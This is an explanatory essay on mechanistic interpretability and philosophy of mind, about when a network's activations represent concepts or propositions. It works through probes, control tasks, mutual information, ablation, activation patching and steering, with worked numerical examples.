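# When a neural network's responses to its inputs count as representing that something is the case

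## Telling things apart and representing that something is so

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples how to turn inputs (a photograph, a passage of text) into outputs (a label, the next word). Nobody writes their rules by hand, so researchers have to work out afterwards how a trained network does what it does. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to do this by studying the network's internal workings. Researchers in the field often claim that some part of a network represents cats, the position of a piece on a board, or the truth of a sentence. The first evidence for such a claim is often that the part responds differently when, say, a cat is present than when one isn't. Whether such a difference amounts to representing that something is the case is an old question in the philosophy of mind, where it was asked about frogs and infants long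 before it was asked about software.

### What is inside a network

A network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The unit's activation for that input is a = f(w·x + b), where x is the list of incoming numbers, w the unit's weights, b the constant and f the function. A common choice of f turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs. After that, the weights usually stay fixed, and only the activations change from one input to the next.

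A layer of 1,000 units therefore produces 1,000 numbers for each photograph. This list is the layer's activation vector, and we can picture it as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space called the activation space.

Early work on image classifiers suggested that single units might correspond to recognisable properties, such as *red* or *vertical edge*. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recounts how this picture came into question as networks grew, and many researchers now look for directions in activation space instead. A direction is given by a vector d of length one, which combines the activations into a single score, a·d, where a is now the whole activation vector. In a layer of two units with d = (0.6, 0.8), the activation vector (5, 0) scores 3 and the vector (3, 4) scores 5. The score depends on both units, so it can rise even when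 the first unit becomes less active. A layer can have many more directions than units if the directions only have to be nearly at right angles to one another.

Here, a feature is a unit or direction that responds to some recognisable kind of input. The literature uses the word inconsistently. The online essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects passages from two well-known interpretability papers in which "feature" sometimes means something inside the network, connected by weights to other features, and sometimes something in the picture, like a dog's head.

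### Vehicle, content and attitude

Philosophers avoid this confusion by distinguishing a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the internal state that represents something, such as a pattern of activations. The content is what the state represents, and it determines how things must be for the state to be correct. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle. We ask about the vehicle when we ask which layer of a classifier holds its dog detector, and about content when we ask whether the detector represents dogs or just fluffy-looking things. In machine learning, as Williams and colleagues point out, "representation" often means any intermediate pattern of activations, so the phrase "the network's representation of the image" may not imply anything about content.

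There are different kinds of content. The concept *dog* has dogs, or the property of being a dog, as its content. Other contents are propositions, which can be true or false. English usually expresses a proposition with a that-clause, such as "that the earth moves" or "that the cat is on the mat", but propositions don't belong to any one language. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Galileo's "La terra si muove" and the English "the earth moves" express the same proposition, and the same state of the world makes it true.

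An attitude is a way of relating to a proposition, such as believing that it will rain, hoping that it will, or supposing that it will in order to work out what would follow. Philosophers sort attitudes by whether they are supposed to fit the world or the world is supposed to fit them. A belief is mistaken if it doesn't match the world, whereas a desire that doesn't match is only unsatisfied.

### Three claims about one unit

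Suppose that a network sorts photographs by what they show, and that one unit in a late layer is strongly active for photographs of cats and close to zero for everything else. Someone might report this in any of three ways:

1. The unit's activity differs between cats and other things.
2. The unit's activity represents cats.
3. The unit's activity represents that a cat is present.

The sentences in this list require quite different facts to make them true. In conversation people move from one to the next without noticing, and often this does no harm.

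The claim that the activity differs is about how a state of the network relates to classes of inputs, and a set of labelled photographs and a record of activations are enough to check it. This relation is statistical and symmetric. If high activity raises the probability of a cat, then a cat raises the probability of high activity. Representation, however, has a direction, since the unit may represent cats but no cat represents the unit. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science includes this asymmetry among the basic constraints on theories of representation. The record also fits more than one description. If all the cats in the photographs have whiskers and pointed ears, and nothing else in them does, then anything the record shows about cats is equally true of whiskered things with pointed ears in those photographs.

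Saying that a unit "represents cats" adds that its state is about something, and picks out one of those descriptions as what the state stands for. But this content is still only a concept, like the word "cat", which is about cats but is neither true nor false on its own. If the unit becomes active for a photograph of a fox, the fact that it represents cats doesn't yet imply that anything has gone wrong, because a person can think of cats while looking at a fox, or at no animal at all.

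Saying that a unit represents that a cat is present adds a condition under which its state is true or false. If the claim is only that the unit's activity differs when a cat is present, a fox that activates the unit just weakens the correlation. But the same response is false, and therefore a misrepresentation, if the unit represents that a cat is present.

It takes an argument to get from the claim that a detector represents *cats* to the claim that it represents *a cat is present*. The unit responds to whatever picture the network is processing, so one might let the picture supply the "here" and "now" and read every burst of activity as a report. That may be right, but other readings fit the same burst. Theorists commonly distinguish indicative contents, which inform, from imperative ones, which direct. The activation record doesn't rule out that the unit's content is closer to "output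 the label *cat*", an instruction that could be a bad one to follow but couldn't be false.

### Seeing a thing and seeing that something is so

The American philosopher Fred Dretske, who later built a theory of content on information, made a closely related distinction about human vision in *Seeing and Knowing* (1969). On his account, seeing a thing requires only visually differentiating it from its immediate surroundings. The viewer may also form beliefs, but doesn't have to. Schwartz (2022), in *Simple Remembering*, gives the formal criterion: there is no proposition P such that "S sees D" entails "S believes P". Someone searching a drawer for a cufflink may see it without noticing it. An infant with good eyes can see Ava waving without having any conception of what waving is.

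Seeing *that* Ava is waving takes much more. What one sees is then a proposition, which attributes waving to Ava. The proposition must be true, since nobody sees that Ava is waving if she isn't. The person who sees it also believes it, knows it, and has the concepts needed to think it. Dretske's later paper *What We See* describes two people looking at a daffodil from the same angle in the same light. It looks the same to both, but only the experienced gardener sees that it is a daffodil. Dretske was worried about people who conclude that someone doesn't see a thing because they don't know some fact about it. With networks, the temptation is the opposite, to conclude that a system represents a fact about cats because it distinguishes them.

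The parallel with the cat unit is loose. For Dretske, differentiating a thing consists in its looking some way to someone, which is a matter of conscious experience. A record of activations doesn't show any such experience, so discrimination by a network requires less than seeing a thing. Seeing that a cat is present also can't be mistaken, whereas a state that represents that a cat is present must be capable of being wrong. Whether such a state also requires belief and concepts is disputed. The difference between being related to a thing and having a content that is true or false of it still carries over.

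Dretske also changed his mind about whether seeing a thing requires differentiating it from its surroundings. In 1969 he held that people cannot see a white sheet of paper pasted on a matching white wall, because they cannot visually separate it from the wall. By 2007 he held that they do see it, because it blocks their view of the wall behind. Overgaard (2024), in *Perceptual occlusion and the differentiation condition*, repairs the later argument and agrees with its conclusion. This dispute doesn't affect the point that differentiating a thing does not amount to seeing that something is so.

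### Active concepts and represented propositions

The philosopher of mind Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, brings a similar division to research on networks. Conceptual interpretability tries to find out which concepts a system is using, such as *cat*, *election* or *Golden Gate Bridge*. Propositional interpretability tries to find out which propositions the system represents and what its attitude to each of them is. Chalmers's example of why concepts aren't enough is a system in which *kill* and *humans* are both active. The system could be representing *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*. (These are commands; the matching propositions are that the system kills humans and that it doesn't.)

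A better list of active concepts would include the negation, but it still wouldn't show what the negation applies to. "Kill the weeds, don't kill the roses" and "Kill the roses, don't kill the weeds" draw on the same concepts.

A system can also take different attitudes toward the proposition it represents. A system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has occurred or might have one as its goal, and that difference is most of what matters to anyone worried about safety. Chalmers adds that in a neural network one would expect to find currently active attitudes in the activations and standing attitudes in the weights. A person's belief during sleep that Paris is the capital of France is a standing attitude. An experiment on activations bears directly only on the active ones.

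Existing methods are better at finding concepts. One method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of very many. In 2024, researchers used this method to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Text about the bridge and pictures of it activate the feature, and amplifying it makes the model's output return to the bridge obsessively. These results don't show what, if anything, the model represents *about* the bridge.

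A probe is a separate classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. Chalmers counts a probe for cats as conceptual and a probe for whether there is a black tile on square e4, in a network trained on the board game Othello, as propositional. But the training procedure doesn't distinguish them. Both probes learn from yes-or-no labels, and one could describe the cat probe's labels as truth values of "there is a cat in this picture". A probe can look propositional because of how someone worded the labels, so evidence that the *network* represents a proposition has to come from elsewhere. Chalmers finds the case for propositional representation stronger when researchers also alter the activations and the network's moves change accordingly.

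Williams and colleagues treat it as an open question how networks might build representations of whole propositions out of representations of objects and properties. Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt the approach altogether. They argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods that map internal states onto categories like belief and desire are too fragile to give the results people want from them.

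### Two starting attitudes, and the order of the tests

Two readers of the same experiment often disagree because they have different standards for what counts as representing. On the liberal view, even simple devices represent; Chalmers accepts that a thermostat represents the temperature. On the demanding view, only a reasoner can represent that something is so, a position close to those of Robert Brandom and Donald Davidson. There is plenty of room between these views. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science puts the alarm calls of vervet monkeys and the chemical signalling by which bacteria respond to their own numbers in a large grey area. There is broad agreement that river pebbles represent nothing. A liberal may accept on fairly modest evidence that the cat unit represents that a cat is present. A demanding reader will answer that a classifier which only outputs labels doesn't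 reason about cats, and testing the unit on more photographs won't change that reader's mind.

Both can agree on the order in which to test the claim that the unit represents that a cat is present. The first test is whether its activity differs reliably between cats and other things, on new photographs as well as old. If it doesn't, there is nothing to interpret. The second test is whether the rest of the network uses that difference. It might not, just as the rings in a tree stump vary with the tree's age and an onlooker can count them, but nothing in the tree responds to their number. Researchers find out by changing the unit's activity and seeing what else changes.

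It makes sense to ask what the state is about (cats, cat-shaped things, or cats and some foxes) and which of its activations are errors only after examining how the network uses it, since on many theories a state's use helps to fix its content. The next questions are about structure. They ask whether the content can be true or false, whether that requires separate parts for the thing and its property, and, when a scene holds several objects, whether the network joins each property to the right one. The last questions are about inference and belief. If the unit represents that a cat is present, does anything follow from that inside the network, such as that an animal is present? And does the state work as something like a belief, or only as a supposition? Someone with a liberal standard for representation might be satisfied before reaching these last questions, but on a demanding standard,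 whether the network represents that a cat is present depends on the answers to them.

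## Measuring whether a state tells inputs apart

The simplest test of the cat unit compares its activations on a few thousand labelled photographs. These must be new to the network, because it may have memorised some of the pictures it was trained on.

In practice, people often look only at the pictures that activate the unit most. Even if the top twenty are all cats, this doesn't show that the unit responds to cats in general, or only to cats. A unit that responded only to close-ups of tabbies would give the same result, and so would one that responded almost as strongly to every fox and rabbit in the collection.

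Network dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, is more systematic. People outline the objects, parts and colours they see in each photograph. The researchers then compare the region where a unit is most active with an outlined region, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. Two regions of 100 pixels each that share 50 pixels score 50/150, or 0.33. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds the results weak. Bau's group counted a unit as matching a concept from a score of 0.04, which two regions of that size reach by sharing 8 pixels, and even the best examples they showed scored no more than 0.30. In one network, as many as 37 units matched "airplane". The matches got worse when the group replaced the units with mixtures of them, so they were not pure chance. A low overlap also doesn't imply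 poor discrimination, since a unit that responded only to cats' faces would cover a small part of each outlined cat but could still separate the photographs with cats from the others.

### Counting information in bits

Discrimination comes in degrees, and mutual information is the standard measure of it. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, 2012) sets out the definitions. The entropy of a variable X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), is our uncertainty about it, in bits if the logarithm has base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between X and Y is I(X:Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains when we know Y. It is zero if X and Y are independent.

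Suppose that 10% of the photographs show cats, and that our unit "fires" (its activation passes some threshold) for 90% of the cats and 10% of everything else. For 1,000 photographs the counts are:

| | Unit fires | Unit silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No cat | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Cats cause only half of the firings because far more of the photographs have no cat. Before we look at the unit, our uncertainty about whether there is a cat is 0.469 bits. If the unit fires, the chance of a cat is one half and the uncertainty is 1 bit. If it doesn't fire, the chance is 10/820, or 1.2%, and the uncertainty is 0.095 bits. The average uncertainty after looking at the unit is 0.18 × 1 + 0.82 × 0.095 = 0.258 bits, so the unit carries 0.469 − 0.258 = 0.21 bits about whether a cat is present.

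Accuracy would not have shown that the unit carries information about cats. Someone who takes every firing to mean "cat" and every silence to mean "no cat" is right about 900 of the 1,000 photographs, but so is someone who ignores the unit and always answers "no cat". Mutual information is 0.21 bits for the unit's responses and zero for the constant answer. It would also be 0.21 bits for a unit that fired exactly when ours was silent, so it doesn't distinguish that unit from ours.

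Dretske held in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) that a signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, and less than 1 given that knowledge alone. When our unit fires, it does not carry the information that a cat is present, because the probability of a cat is only 0.5. When the unit does not fire, it does not carry the information that no cat is present either, because a 1.2% chance of a cat remains.

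Dretske required a probability of 1, rather than 0.9 or 0.99, because he wanted information to survive being passed on. If a light carries the information that a switch is closed, and the closed switch carries the information that a door is open, then the light should carry the information that the door is open. With a threshold of 0.9, each link could meet the threshold while the whole chain fell to 0.81. Likewise, two independent facts that each have a probability of 0.9 have a joint probability of only 0.81.

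Hardly any unit in a trained network will meet Dretske's requirement. He eased it by holding the background conditions fixed, so that a fuel gauge can carry information about the tank as long as a broken wire isn't a real possibility in the circumstances. One could similarly test a network only on photographs where every firing comes from a cat, but then the result depends heavily on the choice of photographs. Information in this sense also can't be false, which is why Dretske later brought in functions to account for error. Most research on networks uses the statistical measure instead. By that measure, the unit carries information *about* whether a cat is present, even if it doesn't carry the information *that* one is present in Dretske's sense.

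Marstaller and colleagues don't think mutual information is enough for representation either, though for a different reason. A camera's memory shares plenty of information with the scene, but they count it as a mere translation. Their measure includes only the information that internal states carry about the world beyond what the sensors currently show. They tested it on simulated agents that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Five of the eight possible sensor readings fitted blocks of either size, so remembering earlier readings helped. An ordinary image classifier would score zero on this measure, because its input image determines all its activations. The measure is therefore good for detecting memory, but it doesn't count perception of what is currently in view as representation.

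### Probes and control tasks

Mutual information also ignores how hard the information is to extract. An image classifier computes everything from the picture, so no layer can carry more information about cats than the pixels do. Similarly, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that the signals leaving the retina already contain information about which object someone is looking at, but need much more processing before simple methods can read it.

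A linear probe tests for the easy format. It computes a score w·a + b from a layer's activation vector a. The researcher fits w and b to labelled examples so that cats score high and other things low, then tests the probe on new examples. A common measure of success, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen cat photograph scores higher than a randomly chosen photograph without a cat, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the unit in the table would get 0.9.

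A probe is itself trained, so if a layer preserves all the information in its input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough examples can learn any task from it, including tasks unrelated to what the network learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model that gives each word in a sentence a vector, to predict the word's part of speech from a list of 45 tags. For a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy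 on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are nearly equally accurate on the real tags. But the large probe does almost as well on nonsense tags, so its 97.3% is poor evidence about ELMo. Its mistakes are another reason for doubt. In company names like "Environmental Systems Co.", it tended to label "Systems" as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe picked up the plural ending and the proper name separately and that it, rather than ELMo, combined them.

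Selectivity can also change the conclusion about which layer of a network represents a property. The linear probe for part of speech is slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity is higher on the second, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and a probe that can identify a word can usually predict its part of speech.

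*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this kind of control task hardly resembles language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where the control seems to give the wrong answer. Its method, which prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier, reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80% lower than on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, though the paper's other tests had found the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that the network contributes nothing when the tags are random. A network that keeps track of which word is which does contribute, because the probe needs that information to memorise the tags.

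The idea has lasted despite these objections. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes, but describes them only as random labels on inputs. It leaves out that each word must keep the same random label every time it occurs. If "dog" got a new random label each time, memorising labels would not help a probe on new sentences, and every probe would look selective.

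Researchers can choose a control's labels to rule out a particular shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes to predict whether copying an internal state from one stage of a language model's written reasoning will succeed in recovering an answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state is. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states from the same position, so that position still predicts the labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

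### What untrained networks can do

Another way to check a result is to repeat the experiment on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang did this too. They kept ELMo's vectors for individual words but replaced its trained layers with untrained ones, and the linear probe still got 96.3% of the parts of speech right. ELMo's trained second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate, but its selectivity is 31.4, compared with 20.6 for the untrained layers.

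Sparse autoencoders need the same check. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used the ordinary trained models and three kinds of randomized ones: the models before training, models with random weights that had the same mean and spread as the trained weights, and models with random weights but the original word vectors. As a further control, they ran the trained models on noise, giving each word a new random vector every time it occurred.

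To test whether a feature made sense, a second language model read passages on which the feature was active and described what the feature responded to. The second model then used that description to judge which words in marked-up passages activated the feature. The test covered 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the scores for noise were near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

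A random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so differences between words in the input survive as differences in the activations. Many of the features in the random networks respond to a single word, such as "small" or "trainers", which makes them easy to describe. The trained network also had features that responded to several related words, such as one for economic development. As a rough measure of abstraction, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased from layer to layer in the trained networks but not in the random ones.

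Heap and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders may well find learned features in trained networks, but that a high average score doesn't prove it. The random networks' features are real too, since the feature for "small" does distinguish "small" from other words. Because this sort of discrimination occurs without training, a researcher who wants to credit it to what a network has *learned* needs to show that the trained network does better than a random one.

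### Getting it right on the wrong basis

A state can pass all these checks and still be tracking the wrong thing. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to slight movements by people who knew the answer. Machine-learning researchers call a classifier a "Clever Hans" when it gets the right answers from an accidental cue, and they call the general problem shortcut learning. insideHPC's *Any better than Clever Hans?* reports that researchers at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute found that even some modern systems rely on such cues.

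Freiesleben's example is a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The researchers who built it in 2016 chose the training photographs to make this happen. As with the cats and their whiskers, if every wolf in the photographs stands on snow and no husky does, new photographs from the same source can't show whether the classifier is detecting wolves or snow. Testing that requires photographs of wolves on grass and huskies on snow. The same problem affects probes through the labels they are trained on. If basketballs are the only orange things in the training set, the direction a probe finds for *basketball* may be one for *orange* instead.

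For a network that sorts sweaters from shoes, Freiesleben lists four kinds of feature it might use: the shapes that define the two classes, reliable signs that people also use (shoelaces), reliable signs that people don't use (a fine texture typical of sweaters), and accidents of the particular collection, such as the background. Networks seem to use all four. A classifier will call a panda a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint for a person to see, and Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that this happens because networks rely on patterns that do predict the right label in ordinary pictures but mean nothing to us. These patterns hold up on new data, so they aren't shortcuts like the snow in the wolf pictures, but they make it risky to name a unit after the human category it lines up with.

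### Pigeons, a parrot and stand-ins for concepts

Psychologists had the same difficulty with animals. In *Complex Visual Concept in the Pigeon* (1964), Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland rewarded pigeons for pecking when a colour slide had people in it. The people varied in number, clothing and position, and some were partly hidden. The birds learned to peck more at slides with people, including slides they had never seen, and on that basis Herrnstein and Loveland credited them with a concept in the paper's title. The experiment couldn't show which features of the slides the birds were using.

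Shigeru Watanabe, Junko Sakamoto and Masumi Wakita (1995) trained pigeons to tell paintings by Monet from paintings by Picasso. The birds could also tell apart new paintings by the two artists, and they treated Cézanne and Renoir like Monet, and Braque and Matisse like Picasso. Turning the Monets, but not the Picassos, upside down disrupted their performance, perhaps because the birds had been relying on the objects in the Monets. The researchers concluded that complex pictures could control the birds' behaviour in a way that suggests categorisation. This conclusion doesn't require that a pigeon thinks of anything as *a Monet* or knows what a painter is.

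In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, the philosopher Boge (2024) takes his standard for concepts from accounts that require more than sorting. One of them, by Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels, draws on the parrot Alex, who answered questions about whether two objects, even unfamiliar ones, had the same colour or shape. On their view, having a concept of one colour requires having concepts of a contrasting colour and of at least two contrasting properties of another kind, such as shapes, that can combine with the colours. Elisabeth Camp's account requires that an animal can recombine its representations systematically and use them when what they represent is absent. Pecking at the right slides isn't enough to meet either standard.

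Boge thinks that deep networks don't meet them either, and that they have "functional concept proxies" instead. These are parts of a network that give it abilities similar to or better than those that concepts give people, but that fail in some circumstances in ways that show they are only substitutes for concepts. His evidence is mainly the kinds of mistakes that networks make and how flexible and systematic human concepts are. He also sees little sign that present networks are conscious, and he thinks consciousness sometimes matters to what concepts do.

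People misapply their concepts too, so the argument works only if networks fail in a different way. Measuring discrimination on ordinary inputs can't show whether they do, because a good stand-in separates cats from other things as well as a concept would. Boge also thinks a network may succeed by tracking stand-in features that hold up on new data but for which no human has a concept, so that no one fully understands its success. He calls this the Actually Smart Hans Problem.

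Freiesleben sets a lower bar, because he uses "representation" in the sense in which the variable m represents mass in Newton's laws. Part of a model represents a learned concept if it becomes active for instances of the concept, and if removing or altering it removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. A concept counts as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. He concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. Part of his evidence is that engineers can reuse pieces of a trained network for new tasks, which wouldn't work if the network had learned only accidental features of its first data set. He doubts that single units represent these concepts. Recording and probing provide evidence about the first condition, but testing the second requires intervention.

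### What a clean result supports

Suppose the cat unit does well on new photographs and on cats against backgrounds where they don't usually appear, and its performance holds up against suitable controls and an untrained network. We can then say that the property is recoverable from the state. At least for the range of photographs tested, someone who sees only the unit's activation can judge whether a photograph contains a cat better than someone who knows only how common cats are.

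Many people in machine learning would already call this representation. Baker and colleagues describe it as the least restrictive notion in use, under which a state represents whatever it statistically depends on, unless the dependence is spurious. They think it is legitimate for some research, but it has odd results. By this definition, your heart rate represents how excited you are, and a neuron that responds to edges represents at the same time an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture.

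The notion also doesn't allow for error. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing glasses that flip the scene, who reaches left for an object on the right. This person's visual system seems to misrepresent the object's position, yet it carries as much information about that position as anyone else's. Likewise, the unit that fires when ours is silent lets an observer who knows about the reversal detect cats equally well, but whether its firing would make the network respond as if to a cat depends on what the later layers do with it.

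## Testing whether the network uses the distinction

A network can carry information that none of its later layers respond to. Suppose a network sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes, and its last layer before the output has two units, the room unit and the spare unit. The network outputs "indoors" whenever the room unit is above zero, and the spare unit's weight in the output is zero. But the spare unit is on for 95% of photographs with a cat and off for 95% of the others, perhaps because engineers adapted the network from one that recognised animals.

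Suppose a researcher tests the network on 1,000 new photographs, half of them with cats. A probe that reads only the spare unit classifies about 950 of them correctly, and the unit carries 0.71 of a possible 1 bit of information about whether a cat is present. If the researcher then sets the spare unit to zero for every photograph, all 1,000 outputs stay the same. The probe's success shows that a researcher can use the network's activations to detect cats, but not that the network uses the difference between cats and other things.

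Neurons in a brain can also carry information that doesn't affect its decisions. Baker and colleagues describe a task in which someone watches a field of moving dots and judges which way the whole field is drifting. Many neurons carry information about the direction of single dots or small clusters, but perhaps only some of these neurons affect the judgement. Neuroscientists say that the brain area MT represents the direction of motion partly because interfering with it changes the decisions monkeys make in tasks like this.

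### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding (2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents some property of the inputs. The pattern must carry information about the property, and the network must use that information to perform its task. It must also be possible, at least in principle, for a particular activation vector to misrepresent the property. Harding takes these criteria from existing philosophy of cognitive science and adds a way to test each one with probes. She offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition.

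To test whether the activations carry information about cats, researchers see whether they can train a probe whose average loss on new examples falls below some threshold. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is high when the probe gives a low probability to the right answer. On average, it can't be lower than the uncertainty about cats that remains once we know the activations, so it sets a minimum for the mutual information. A probe that reads the spare unit and always gives its answer a probability of 95% has an average loss of 0.29 bits, so the activations carry at least 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits.

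Use is harder to test, because nobody knows how the later layers read the activations. We can write out all their arithmetic, but it isn't in terms of cats or nouns. Harding therefore lets a set of probes stand in for the later layers. The set includes only successful probes that are plausible stand-ins, for example because they are linear and no bigger than they need to be. In her ablation step, the experimenter then changes the activation vector so that every probe's prediction about the property becomes less certain.

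The simplest ablation removes one direction d from the activation vector a, which gives a′ = a − (a·d)d. With d = (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier example, the vector (5, 0) scores 3. Ablation turns it into (3.2, −2.4), which scores 0. The later layers then run as usual on the altered vector, and the experimenter compares the new output with the old one. Removing one direction may leave the same information available in others, so one method trains a new probe on what remains, removes the direction it finds, and repeats until linear probes fail. Harding points out that a non-linear probe may still succeed then.

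The ablation must also leave the other information in the activations intact. Suppose 80% of the cat photographs show indoor scenes and 80% of the others show outdoor ones, and the network relies on a unit that accurately distinguishes indoor from outdoor scenes. A probe can predict from that unit whether a photograph shows a cat with 80% accuracy. Deleting the unit would ruin the network's output, and an experimenter might conclude that the network was using information about cats when it was using information about rooms.

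Harding therefore requires probes for every other property to give nearly the same predictions before and after the ablation. Nobody can train a probe for every property, so researchers have to choose properties that might explain the behaviour. They can also check whether the ablation has larger side effects than a random change of the same size. If two properties are too closely correlated for anyone to change the information about one without the other, Harding allows that it may be indeterminate which of them the state represents.

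How the output gets worse also matters. In an example that Harding credits to a referee, a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If ablating the distinction between singular and plural leaves the two words at 50% each, that is evidence that the model was using the distinction. If the model instead switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its performance may be worse, but it is still matching the verb to a singular subject.

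To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter corrects the state instead of removing information from it. In Harding's hypothetical example, BERT, a language model trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One hypothesis is that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. The experimenter shifts the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, the original state misrepresented the word.

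The spare unit passes the information test but fails the test for use. Its value doesn't match 50 of the 1,000 photographs. Correcting those values would not improve any output, so by Harding's test they aren't misrepresentations either.

Ablating a state may leave the output unchanged even if the network uses that state. This is a greater concern in early layers, because later layers may compensate for the loss. A large change can also push the activations far outside their normal range, and the output may then go wrong for reasons unrelated to the property. Harding suggests measuring the effect on the next layer as well as on the final output. This fits one of the two senses of "use" that Baker and colleagues distinguish, in which a state has to affect the system but not behavior. For example, neurons that hold something in working memory affect the memory system even if the animal never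 acts on what it remembered.

### Patching and steering

Activation patching copies a state from one run of a network into another. Chalmers describes its best-known use, by Kevin Meng and colleagues in 2022. They gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it produced "Paris". They ran it again but corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer produced "Paris". Then they kept the corruption but restored the original activations at one place at a time, to see which places mattered most for getting "Paris" back. Restoring the last layer at the last word had the largest effect, since the output comes straight from it. Restoring certain activations in a middle layer had the next largest.

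The group then altered the middle layer so that the model produced "Rome" instead. The altered model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the Eiffel Tower, so the change affected more than one sentence. But it didn't work in reverse, since "Rome has a tower called" did not lead to "The Eiffel Tower". Chalmers takes this as a sign that the method hasn't found a robust representation of the proposition.

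Researchers also patch between two inputs, such as sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun, by copying a state from the network's run on one into its run on the other. The inserted state is therefore one that the network actually produces. Harding objects that this method takes for granted much of what the experiment is supposed to establish. We have to assume that the state represented the property correctly in the run it was copied from, and that the two inputs don't differ in any other way that the network responds to. Such pairs are easy to find for pronouns but hard to find for most other properties.

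Steering adds a multiple of a direction d to the activations while the model produces text, a′ = a + αd, where α sets the strength of the change. Anthropic steered its model Claude 3 Sonnet this way by amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The feature comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), whose largest sparse autoencoder had 34 million features. According to Anthropic, the feature responds to mentions of the bridge in languages including English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek.

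This is better evidence than a record of activations, because inputs about the bridge activate the feature and the feature moves the output towards the bridge. But steering shows only that strengthening the feature *can* have this effect, not that its normal, weaker activity makes any difference in an ordinary conversation. Testing that would require removing the feature while the model answers questions about San Francisco and seeing whether the answers get worse.

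The feature's name is doubtful too. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes on an online forum, objects that when the feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. The name fits only the feature's strongest activations. Chalmers notes that other bridges can also activate the feature.

Later work was also less encouraging about steering with such features. *AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared several methods for steering two of Google's Gemma models and detecting concepts in them. Asking for a concept in the prompt steered the models better than any of the methods that altered activations, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either steering or detection. These results are a reason to look for better tools than sparse autoencoders, but they don't settle whether Claude 3 Sonnet represented the bridge.

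### How an intervention can mislead

Even if a patch changes the output exactly as predicted, the patched state may not be the one the network normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a direction can activate a dormant pathway, one that could affect the output but normally doesn't.

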